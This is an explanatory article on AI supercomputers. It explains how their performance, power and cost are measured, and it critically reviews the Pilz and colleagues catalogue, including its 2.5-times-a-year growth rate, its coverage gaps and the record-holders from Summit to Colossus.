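# Growth trends in the size, power and ownership of leading AI supercomputers

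## What an AI supercomputer is and how its size is measured

An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialised chips on a single campus that can train and run artificial intelligence models. Engineers also call it a GPU cluster, because most of these systems contain graphics processing units. In 2019, governments and universities owned most of the leading systems and used them for science, but companies own most of the leading systems today.

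The machines have also grown much larger. At the start of 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study based on a catalogue of about 500 systems, reports that Summit had 27,648 chips and needed 13 megawatts (MW) of electricity. In late 2026 the largest known site by power is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing equipment there uses 1,037 MW, some eighty times Summit's figure. A site of that size uses about as much electricity as a million American homes.

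### What the chips do

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running the model means repeatedly multiplying large grids of numbers together. An ordinary processor does this slowly. An AI chip has circuits built to do many of these multiplications at once, and fast memory to supply those circuits with data. NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are all AI chips.

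One chip is still far too slow to train a large model. Epoch AI calculates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take just under two hours on Colossus, the 200,000-chip system that xAI had running in Memphis by March 2025. That is just under 400,000 chip-hours, so one of those chips would need up to 45 years.

When training is split across many chips, each chip works through its own portion of the data and calculates how the weights should change. All the chips must then combine their results before any of them can take the next step, and they repeat this many thousands of times. A slow connection anywhere holds up every chip, so developers want their training chips close together on a very fast network.

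Serving users, or inference, requires less coordination between chips than training does. A small group of chips can answer one person's question without exchanging data with the groups answering other people's, so a company can spread this work over many places. Inference also depends heavily on how quickly memory can deliver data to the circuits. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed for sale in China. It has about a seventh of the raw computing speed of NVIDIA's H100 but matches it on some inference tasks. Raw speed is therefore a better guide to what a system can train than to how many users it can serve.

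### Peak performance and numerical precision

Analysts usually measure a system's size by its peak performance in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Peak performance is the number of chips multiplied by the maximum speed the manufacturer advertises for each.

Chips run below their peak speed in real work. When Pilz and colleagues compare supercomputers with the training runs of known models, they assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak. Software also affects how useful a chip is. They cite an assessment by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100, although its advertised speed is higher.

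A peak figure also means little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes rounding cruder, but each number needs less memory and circuitry, so the chip can process more of them per second. AI developers mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have since moved largely to 8.

At 16 bits the arithmetic for the two machines is short. Summit's chip, the NVIDIA V100, has an advertised 16-bit speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the H100 reaches about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. (Some of Colossus's chips are H200s, which compute at the same speed and have more memory.)

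- Summit: 27,648 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Colossus: 200,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Colossus thus had about 57 times Summit's peak performance. A footnote in Pilz and colleagues puts Summit at 3.5 × 10¹⁹, but this is ten times too high, since their main text says Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's performance.

A supercomputer's stated peak performance can depend greatly on the choice of precision. For Lux, a machine that Oak Ridge added in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers, up 14%* (2026) gives a peak of 317 petaFLOP/s (3.17 × 10¹⁷) with 64-bit numbers, 20 exaFLOP/s (2 × 10¹⁹) with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. The largest figure is 126 times the smallest for the same hardware.

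No single precision is right for a study that spans six years. Using the fastest format each chip offers makes machines from the early 2020s look stronger than they were in practice, because some had 8-bit circuits before developers had learned to train with them. Using 16-bit figures throughout leaves out the real gains from the later move to 8 bits. Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit figures for their trends and report that using each chip's fastest format gives mostly similar results.

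### The H100-equivalent

Numbers like 10²⁰ are hard to picture, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents: the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does the conversion at 8 bits, on the ground that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers:

H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s)

The divisor is half the figure in NVIDIA's data sheet, because NVIDIA quotes the speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that applies only when many of the numbers are zero and that most training does not use. An analyst who halves the data-sheet figure for some chips but forgets to do so for others will be off by a factor of two.

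A supercomputer's size in H100-equivalents depends on the numerical precision used for the comparison. Dividing Summit's 16-bit peak performance by the H100's gives about 3,500 H100-equivalents. However, the matrix circuits in Summit's V100 chips do not handle 8-bit numbers. When comparing countries, Pilz and colleagues divide a chip's performance at the lowest precision it supports by the H100's 8-bit peak, which puts Summit at about 1,750. Older machines therefore look smaller on an 8-bit scale, and growth looks faster.

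### Why chip counts, power and cost give different rankings

Besides peak performance, common measures of an AI supercomputer's size are its number of chips, electrical power and hardware cost. These measures tend to rise together, but they can rank the same two systems differently.

China's Tianhe-2, built in 2013, had 48,000 AI chips and needed 24 MW, both well above Summit's figures. But its chips were so much slower that by January 2019 it was not among the ten fastest AI supercomputers. Current sites also rank differently by power and by performance. New Carlisle leads by power, but Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, in Memphis, first by computing performance, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 818,000. Amazon installs its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, while xAI's sites mainly use NVIDIA's, and Colossus 2 delivers about 50% more computing performance per megawatt.

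Hardware cost covers chips, servers and networking, but not land, buildings or electricity. Summit's hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and Colossus's an estimated $7 billion, so Colossus cost 35 times as much for 57 times the performance. Cost is the least certain of the four measures because buyers negotiate prices in private. Pilz and colleagues cite a report that Oak Ridge got its chips at close to half price.

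Performance affects what a developer could train, power affects how much electricity the grid has to supply, and cost affects who can afford to build. Owners often announce only the chip count, so analysts have to work out the other figures from it.

### Power capacity and actual consumption

An AI supercomputer's power in megawatts can be measured in several ways. IT power is the electrical capacity that the computing equipment needs. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and the losses in converting electricity from one voltage to another. For a site full of recent NVIDIA servers, Epoch AI estimates that of every 100 MW entering the facility at peak, about 41 reach the AI chips themselves. About 30 more run other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors and network switches, and the remaining 29 go to cooling and other overheads.

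The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Operators normally publish an annual average, and Google's for 2025 was 1.09. The ratio at full load matters more for sizing a site, and it is higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The 96 sites in its database have a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, so a comparison that mixes the two can easily be off by 30%. The eightyfold rise from Summit to New Carlisle probably mixes them, because New Carlisle's figure leaves out cooling and Summit's may well include it.

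Both figures measure capacity, the most power a site could draw. Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity, because some chips sit idle and others are down for maintenance. For government supercomputers, the reported figure is often the average draw during a benchmark test. Where Pilz and colleagues had both the average and the peak for the same supercomputer, the peak was about 1.5 times the average, so they scaled up the benchmark figures by that factor.

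### One campus or one machine

It is hard to say where one AI supercomputer ends and the next begins. Pilz and colleagues drew the boundary around a contiguous campus, and counted a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one when it opened. They considered three other boundaries: a single building, a fixed distance of a few miles, or any set of chips that can train a model together. A single building is too narrow, since fast links often run between neighbouring buildings. The ability to train a model together is the most relevant criterion, but owners almost never publish the network details needed to apply it.

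They also kept systems whose networks might be too slow for large training runs, reasoning that an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the system's cost.

Epoch AI's newer database counts AI data centres, or sites, which are a broader category than supercomputers. A site is one or more buildings near each other, usually within about 10 km, with a shared owner or operator. The buildings may or may not have a network between them, so a site with a million H100-equivalents could be one machine, several separate machines, or a training cluster beside halls that only serve users. Counting by campus also misses machines that span several campuses, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both used to train models.

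### How to read a growth rate

Analysts describe growth in this field by a yearly factor. Something that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year is 6.25 times as large after two years. On an ordinary chart, steady growth of this kind is a curve that gets steeper, but plotting the logarithm of each value turns it into a straight line whose slope gives the yearly factor.

Pilz and colleagues took the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, between January 2019 and the start of March 2025. They plotted the logarithm of each system's 16-bit performance against its opening date and fitted a straight line through the points. The slope corresponds to growth of 2.5 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. That interval accounts only for the scatter of the points around the line, not for systems that nobody reported.

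A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year doubles every 12 · ln 2 / ln *g* months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 22 | 6 times |
| 1.6 | 18 | 10 times |
| 2.0 | 12 | 32 times |
| 2.5 | 9 | 98 times |
| 3.3 | 7 | 391 times |

Doubling times of nine and seven months sound much alike, but after five years they differ by a factor of four.

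The result also depends on which systems go into the fit. From Summit, the record-holder in January 2019, to Colossus, the record-holder in March 2025, there was a 57-fold rise, or about 1.9 times a year. This is slower than the fitted rate of 2.5 times a year because Summit, which opened in 2018 and so is not in the fit, was far ahead of most machines that followed it. Pilz and colleagues found several other systems from 2017 and 2018 well above their trend line, but could not tell whether those were truly the largest until 2021 or whether their data for the following years had gaps. The factor of 2.5 therefore describes the typical new machine in the top ten rather than the single largest machine.

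### Why the Top500 list does not settle the matter

The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations. Its long, consistent history makes it the best source on traditional supercomputers, but it is a poor source on AI supercomputers.

Entry to the TOP500 list is voluntary. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, note that owners test their own machines with almost no independent checks, and that most systems of the largest cloud companies have been missing for about a decade. Those companies have little reason to take part, because the test would occupy expensive chips that could be earning money, and competitors could learn from the result what they have. None of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database is in the list's current top ten.

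Linpack also uses 64-bit numbers, which AI work does not need. The fastest machine on Linpack since June 2026 has been LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen with no AI accelerators. TOP500 (2026) reported a Linpack speed of 2.198 exaFLOP/s for it, ahead of 1.809 for El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. On a companion test that allows lower precision and is closer to AI work, El Capitan was more than twice as fast, at 16.7 exaFLOP/s compared with 7.92 for LineShine.

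The lack of new Chinese systems was another large gap for some years. Pilz and colleagues wrote that Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. In June 2025 TOP500 recorded a fall in China's total from 63 machines to 46, with no new ones. LineShine was the first new Chinese entry after that gap, and *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (ServerNews, 2026) reported that a China Telecom cloud system joined it in November 2026. But these are isolated entries. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (Qazinform, 2026) counts 18 Chinese machines now on the list against 163 for the United States, though that ratio does not measure AI capacity.

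The list is still useful as a baseline for growth. Benhari and colleagues estimate that Linpack performance doubles every 1.87 years, which is growth of about 1.45 times a year, and Pilz and colleagues use this as the historical rate for the top machine. That rate looks too low for the whole period. The leader of the first list, in 1993, ran at about 60 gigaFLOP/s (6 × 10¹⁰), and the leader in 2023, Oak Ridge's Frontier, was some 20 million times faster, which requires growth of about 1.75 times a year. A rate near 1.45 does fit the decade after 2013, when Benhari and colleagues also see a clear slowdown. Leading AI supercomputers have grown much faster than either rate.

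Since then the list has slowed further. LineShine's score is only 1.8 times what Frontier's was three years earlier, or growth of about 1.2 times a year. In November 2026 TOP500 counted just 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and the combined speed of all 500 machines had risen by 4.4% in six months, even though demand for computing hardware was at a record high. The organisers, quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), attribute this to growth moving to "AI factories", huge corporate clusters, most of which never appear on the list.

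## The catalogue of public reports: computing performance and chip counts

Companies that keep their AI supercomputers off the Top500 list still mention them in press releases, research papers and sales material. Pilz and colleagues built their catalogue from these mentions. A few analysis firms, including SemiAnalysis and Omdia, already had databases of AI hardware, but they sell access to subscribers, usually keep their methods private and concentrate on current systems. No comprehensive public dataset existed for measuring how fast AI supercomputers had grown since 2019.

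### How the researchers found the systems

The collection began with Google alerts for the phrase "AI supercomputer", which ran from June 2023 to August 2024. The team then automated the search, dividing the period from January 2019 to March 2025 into consecutive 12-day windows and running nine searches in each, for phrases such as "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". Short windows help keep the most famous machines from crowding out the rest. Each window could return up to 160 results, or about 30,000 across the roughly 190 windows, and the searches led to more than 20,000 different websites. The team also searched country by country for each year, with queries like "Albania AI supercomputer".

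GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then listed any AI supercomputers mentioned in the text of each page, with the number and type of chips if the page gave them. After the team merged repeated names, about 2,500 possible systems remained. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more sources on each one, and checked the results by hand. Epoch AI's staff checked more than 500 of the entries again, concentrating on outliers, most of the Chinese systems, and machines that were very large for their time.

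The manual checks should catch chip counts that the language model made up but cannot catch systems that it overlooked, so the method is more likely to miss real machines than to add false ones.

The Top500 list supplied more entries. It gives the number of accelerator cores in a machine, not chips, so the team divided each machine's core count by the known number of cores per chip. They tested this method on machines with known chip counts. Other entries came from Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models, the published results of MLPerf (a set of speed tests for AI hardware) and a website that lists GPUs for rent.

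Two analysts who read Chinese searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. Pilz and colleagues do not describe how the analysts searched, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports have since lost their content or now carry malware.

### Which systems count

To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1% of the leading system's performance. That threshold rises as the leading system grows. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a cluster of 1,500 H100s could qualify in early 2024 but not a year later.

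Owners often expand a machine after it opens. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), an upgrade gets its own entry if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. One site can therefore appear in the catalogue several times.

The full dataset has 825 entries, and Pilz and colleagues removed many of them before calculating any trends:

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
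|---|---|---|
| Below the 1% threshold, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single system on one campus | 36 | 598 |
| Existence or details too uncertain | 15 | 583 |
| Planned but not yet running in March 2025 | 113 | 470 |

The catalogue is usually described as covering 500 systems, which refers to the 501 entries from 2019 to 2025 before the team removed duplicates and planned machines. Of the final 470 systems, 389 opened in 2019 or later. The team kept the 81 older ones mainly to establish which machines were already in the top ten when the study period began.

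The growth rates come from the 57 of the 389 newer systems that entered the top ten. The others affect the rates only by showing which systems belonged in the top ten.

### Growth in performance, chip count and speed per chip

Total performance grew 2.5 times a year. To explain this growth, Pilz and colleagues fitted separate lines to the number of chips and the performance per chip, and found that each grew 1.6 times a year. The table gives more exact figures, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Its last column repeats the analysis using the fastest number format each chip offers, whether 32, 16 or 8 bits.

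| Yearly growth factor | 16-bit performance | Fastest available format |
|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 2.55 (2.34–2.78) |
| Number of chips | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.46 (1.29–1.64) |
| Performance per chip | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) | 1.77 (1.62–1.94) |

Because peak performance is chip count times speed per chip, the two parts add up on a logarithmic scale. The slopes of the fitted lines then add up as well, which means that the yearly factors multiply:

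1.60 × 1.60 = 2.56

This is slightly above the fitted 2.54. Rounding could explain the difference, and so could a few systems with no recorded chip count.

The number of chips in the leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, or about 17 over six years. Together, these increases made the systems about 280 times as fast. Hardware cost and power grew more slowly than performance, roughly doubling each year, because a better chip's price and power use rise less than its speed.

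At 16 bits, more chips and better chips contributed equally to growth, but this split depends on the choice of precision. With the fastest available format, total growth is almost the same, but better chips account for about 60% of it on the logarithmic scale and larger numbers of chips for 40%. This is because newer chips gain extra speed from their 8-bit circuits, all of which is counted in the performance-per-chip row. The claim that leading systems grew by about 2.5 times a year is therefore more reliable than any claim about where the growth came from.

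### Why speed per chip rose faster in the leading systems

AI chips in general improve more slowly than the chips in leading systems, whose speed grows 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed across machine-learning hardware grows 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Over six years, that makes chips about 6 times as fast, compared with 17 times for those in the leading systems.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that this is because leading systems mostly contain leading chips, while the general trend includes average ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because a buyer who always picks the best chip will stay ahead of the average but will pull further ahead only if the best chips improve faster than the rest.

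The timing of new chip generations probably explains much of the difference. The H100s in Colossus are 7.9 times as fast as the V100s in Summit. Over the six years and two months of the study, that is growth of 1.4 times a year, almost the same as for chips in general. But the leading systems improved unevenly. V100s supplied more than 90% of the catalogue's total performance between 2019 and 2021. The A100, NVIDIA's next generation, was the most common chip by 2023, and H100s supplied more than half of the total performance by July 2024.

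On a chart this looks like a staircase, with the early points on a low step and the late points on a high one. The best straight line through these points is steeper than a line drawn from the first to the last. Some early leaders also had chips slower than the V100, which would make the fitted line steeper still. The factor of 1.6 fairly describes the top ten between 2019 and 2025, but it probably overstates how much faster the best chips become each year.

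Chip counts show a similar gap between the fitted line and the endpoints. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, which is also growth of 1.4 times a year. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that including pre-2019 machines in the fit would probably lower the chip-count growth rate.

### The record-holders from Summit to Colossus

Pilz and colleagues list five systems as the world's leader between 2019 and March 2025. Their table gives the leader each June, so it does not show exactly when each new system took the lead.

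| Leading system | Listed as leader | Number of chips | 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 16-bit FLOP/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2019, June 2020 | 27,648 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ |
| Sunway OceanLight | June 2021 | about 108,000 | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | June 2022, June 2023 | 37,632 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | June 2024 | 24,576 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ |
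| Colossus | March 2025 | 200,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.98 × 10²⁰ |

**Summit** is the best documented of the five. *Summit Architecture Overview* (Atchley, 2018), an Oak Ridge presentation, lists 4,608 nodes with six V100s each and gives a 16-bit peak of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL's 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World's Fastest* calculates 3.456 × 10¹⁸ from the chip's specifications and calls Oak Ridge's number slightly more conservative. Both figures agree with the table above. In an early test on genetic data, Summit reached 1.88 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 54% of its peak.

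**Sunway OceanLight** is the least certain entry. It is in China, possibly Qingdao, and its specifications have to be pieced together from scientific papers by people who used it. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* reports that the largest configuration in any known test had 107,520 processors, each with a 16-bit speed of 55.3 teraFLOP/s (5.53 × 10¹³). Multiplying the two gives the total in the table. In *New Sunway*, Lockwood found three different processor counts in published sources, but they differ by less than half a percent.

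A bigger problem is whether OceanLight belongs in the catalogue. Its processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to call them AI chips. They included the machine because its processors support 16-bit arithmetic and it was fast enough for the top ten. Including it makes a Chinese government machine the first AI supercomputer to pass 100,000 chips, in 2021. No other record-holder in the table passed that number before Colossus.

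**Frontier**, at Oak Ridge, had about a third as many chips as OceanLight but 2.4 times the performance. Whether it led when it opened in May 2022 depends on the numerical precision used to compare systems. The example entry in Epoch AI's field definitions ranks Frontier second, with 92% of the performance of the Microsoft cluster associated with GPT-4. That ranking uses each system's fastest format. Frontier's chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so the Microsoft cluster's lead must come from 8-bit arithmetic, which few developers were using for training in 2022. At 16 bits, Frontier was ahead. If 8-bit performance counts, a company may have overtaken the public sector two years earlier than the table suggests.

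**Meta GenAI 2024a** entered the catalogue through a company announcement. In March 2024, Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, which it was using to train its Llama 3 models, and said it aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. The record-holder therefore contained only 7% of the H100s Meta was aiming for. Meta or another company could easily have been running a larger, unannounced cluster in June 2024.

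Colossus had eight times the performance of Meta's cluster. Both use chips with the same peak speed, so the whole increase came from the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues believe Colossus had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Epoch AI puts the leading cluster at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, so the record doubled again in the first months of 2025.

The performance record grew unevenly rather than by a steady 2.5 times a year. It rose sevenfold from June 2019 to June 2024, or about 1.5 times a year, and then eightfold in the next nine months. The record-holder's chip count fell from about 108,000 in 2021 to 38,000 in 2022 and 25,000 in 2024, while record performance kept rising. Chip counts show steady growth only across the whole top ten.

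### How much of the world's capacity is in the catalogue

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the catalogue includes 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of early 2025. They checked this partly by comparing their chip counts with public estimates of how many chips of each type manufacturers had produced by the end of 2024.

| Chip type | Estimated production | In the catalogue | Coverage reported |
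|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| NVIDIA H20 (for China) | 1 million | none | 0% |

The production estimates are rough. The lower figure for H100s comes from press reports of shipments. The higher one assumes that NVIDIA made about a million in each quarter of 2024, based on an analyst's estimate for the last quarter. The coverage percentages also contain small errors, since 830,000 chips are 18–33% of the estimated production, slightly below the reported range. Across all chip types, the catalogue includes about 1.2 million of an estimated 9.6–13.1 million chips.

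The differences between chip types have a commercial explanation. NVIDIA and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicity about successful installations. Google uses its TPUs in its own data centres and has little reason to describe more than a few of them. The search method may add to the imbalance, since three of the nine search phrases named an NVIDIA chip.

Coverage also varies between companies. For Meta, the catalogue lists 149,000 H100s, or 43% of the 350,000 the company planned to have by the end of 2024, which is a target rather than a count of installed chips. Coverage is 14–25% for Microsoft and 5% for Google's H100s. The catalogue contains none of Apple's estimated 180,000 H100s and none of Tencent's. Pilz and colleagues give two figures for Amazon's cloud business, 10% in their summary and zero in their detailed comparison.

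The catalogue probably includes a much larger share of the largest systems than of AI chips in general, but it still misses many of those systems. The team took the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025 and looked for a system in the catalogue that the developer could have used. They found one for 12 of the 25, although they had official confirmation for only about a third of the 25. The runs with no match included GPT-4o and all three of the Claude models on the list.

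### Which results the gaps put at risk

Any total taken directly from the catalogue is far too low. If the catalogue contains 10–20% of the world's capacity, the true total is five to ten times as large. Comparisons between individual companies or chip makers are also unreliable. A ranking by catalogue entries would put Meta ahead of Google mainly because Meta publishes more, and Pilz and colleagues avoid such comparisons for this reason. A single unreported machine could also change which system holds the record.

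Missing systems affect the growth rate less. If the catalogue always missed the same share of systems, and the missing ones were about as large as those it found, the fitted line would keep the same slope. Even if the true leaders were always twice as large as the known ones, the line would move up without getting steeper. The growth rate would be distorted if the share of systems missed changed over time. News coverage of AI grew enormously after 2022, which may have made later systems easier to find and so exaggerated the growth. Increasing secrecy among companies would have the opposite effect.

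If the leading supercomputers at the start of 2019 were really twice as large as those in the catalogue, and this error shrank steadily to nothing by March 2025, growth would have been about 2.3 times a year instead of 2.5. If the twofold error was at the 2025 end instead, growth would have been about 2.8 times a year. Both values lie outside the published interval of 2.35 to 2.74, which accounts only for scatter around the trend line. An error that large seems unlikely in 2025, because people would have to have missed several very large sites. It is easier to believe for 2019, when far fewer people were looking.

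China offers a partial test of whether coverage has changed. The market research firm IDC publishes estimates of the country's total 16-bit computing performance, and Pilz and colleagues compared these with the Chinese systems in their catalogue:

| End of year | Catalogue (FLOP/s) | IDC (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.50 × 10¹⁹ | 14% |
| 2021 | 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | 1.55 × 10²⁰ | 12% |
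| 2022 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 2.60 × 10²⁰ | 13% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.17 × 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20% |

Coverage stayed between 10% and 20%, which the team takes as a sign of consistency, but it doubled in the last year, which is enough to affect a growth rate. From 2020 to 2024, the catalogue's Chinese total grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and IDC's by 1.8. From 2020 to 2023, the catalogue's grew by only 1.6 a year, while IDC's still grew by 1.8. The catalogue's growth rate can therefore be about a tenth too high or too low, depending on the end date. These figures are for national totals rather than top-ten systems, and IDC's include chips that would not qualify for the catalogue, so the errors in the main trend could be smaller or larger.

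Pilz and colleagues say that the distribution is still "broadly representative" despite the coverage problem, and they repeat this in their online summary. They argue that the move from public to private ownership is too large for missing data to explain, especially as companies are more secretive than governments. They also say they could check the country shares against other evidence. They concede that their low coverage limits precision and that adding one system can noticeably change the distribution.

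The ownership argument is convincing because the likely bias runs against the finding. It is harder to accept that the catalogue as a whole is "broadly representative", because it includes at least a fifth of all H100s, by the team's estimate, and almost none of the chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. Those companies' systems could have grown at a different rate, and the catalogue includes too few of them to show whether they did.

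### Uncertain dates and chip counts

A growth rate also depends on when each system began operating, and owners seldom announce the exact date. The team wanted the day when at least 80% of a system's chips were ready for use. They usually had to use the first date a source confirmed the system was running, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. Some owners announce a system before it is available, which would make the date too early.

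If every date were three months late, the trend line would move to the right without changing its slope. The estimated size of a leading system on any given day would be about a fifth too low, because the trend rises by 26% in three months. The growth rate would change only if the delays grew longer or shorter over the years. That may have happened, since journalists followed Colossus far more closely than anyone followed a corporate cluster in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues do not estimate the effect.

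Chip counts are also sometimes vague. In 2020 Amazon advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr has offered "thousands" of AMD's MI300X chips. The team turned such phrases into numbers and explained their reasoning in the notes to each entry. When they knew a system's power capacity but not its chips, they sometimes estimated its performance from the chips it most likely had. An error in one entry has little effect on a trend line through 57 points, but if companies' wording tends to hide how large their clusters are, careful estimates will be too low.

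### The large machines of 2017 and 2018

The fit leaves out Summit and the other large systems of 2017 and 2018 because Pilz and colleagues considered their pre-2019 data too sparse. For 2016 to 2018, they used about 80% fewer search terms, solely to identify which machines were already in the top ten.

The starting date matters because the leading machines grew slowly at first. A fit that began in 2017 would probably start from a higher level and so give a slower rate. The team treats the older machines separately because governments built them for scientific research, not for large AI training runs. That is reasonable for measuring how quickly AI developers' resources grew. But Summit and other government machines still count towards the top ten after 2019, and the fit includes Frontier, also a scientific machine. Excluding all the scientific machines would raise the growth rate, since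 the leading company-owned systems grew faster than the top ten as a whole.

### The hidden Chinese entries

Outside researchers can download the dataset but cannot check its Chinese entries, because Epoch AI removes those systems' names and source links and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It does this to protect its sources, after reports that Chinese organisations had become less open when American think tanks began writing about their systems. Researchers can ask for access to the full data.

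Rounding to one significant figure can change a value by up to a third, as when 15,000 chips becomes 20,000. The filtered public file has grown slightly since the study, to 482 records, but only 284 of these list an owner and 283 a chip type. Chinese systems probably account for most of the roughly 200 records without this information. Anyone who repeats the calculation from the public file should get a similar growth rate, though probably not an identical one, and won't be able to check the data on the Chinese systems.

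Pilz and colleagues considered whether growing secrecy had distorted their results. American sanctions on several Chinese supercomputing organisations in 2019 and 2021 gave owners a reason to publish less, and the number of Chinese systems entering the catalogue fell in 2021 and 2022 before rising again in 2024. The team concludes that secrecy had little effect on its coverage, but cannot say whether a peak in China's share of the catalogue was real or came from gaps in the data. That share rose from about 20% in early 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%.

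### The dataset since 2025

In July 2025, the dataset's web page, *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), said that major new systems would generally be added within a month of their announcement. Epoch AI later renamed the dataset. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* explains that the new name reflects the dataset's broad coverage, since many of the clusters do work unrelated to AI or lack the fast networks that the most demanding AI training needs.

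Epoch AI last updated the catalogue on 13 March 2026 and now marks it as deprecated. It refers users to its database of AI data centres, which relies on satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 this newer database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity at 86 sites, far more than the catalogue ever did. However, the record-size trends that Epoch AI has published from the newer database begin in 2024, so the catalogue is still the main public source on how fast the leading AI supercomputers grew from 2019 to 2023.

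## Power demand and hardware cost calculated from chip counts

Owners who announce an AI supercomputer's chip count seldom publish its power demand or price. Pilz and colleagues found owner-reported power figures for only 15% of the systems in their catalogue and estimated the rest. The few published prices come mostly from government projects. The growth rates for power and cost therefore depend heavily on two short formulas, both based on the number and type of chips.

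### The power formula

Chip makers publish a thermal design power (TDP) for most chips, which is roughly the most power the chip draws at full load. The H100's is 700 watts. To get the peak power of a whole system, Pilz and colleagues multiply:

Peak power = chip TDP × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 adds the other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. It comes from the specifications of NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server that holds eight H100s. The PUE then adds cooling and electrical losses. For Colossus in 2025:

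- Chips: 700 W × 200,000 = 140 MW
- All computing equipment: 140 MW × 2.03 ≈ 284 MW
- Whole facility: 284 MW × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

The team rounds this to 300 MW, about as much as 250,000 American households use.

The PUE values are partly guesses. The 2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report put the 2023 average at 1.14 for specialised AI facilities and 1.43 for all American data centres. The team assumed the same gap of 0.29 in every other year, which gives AI facilities an average of 1.22 in 2019 and 1.10 in 2025.

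Even the figures labelled "reported" involve some modelling. For Top500 machines, the team scaled the average power during the benchmark up to a peak, then multiplied it by the year's PUE. Other owners' figures cover either the computing equipment alone or the whole facility, and it isn't always clear which.

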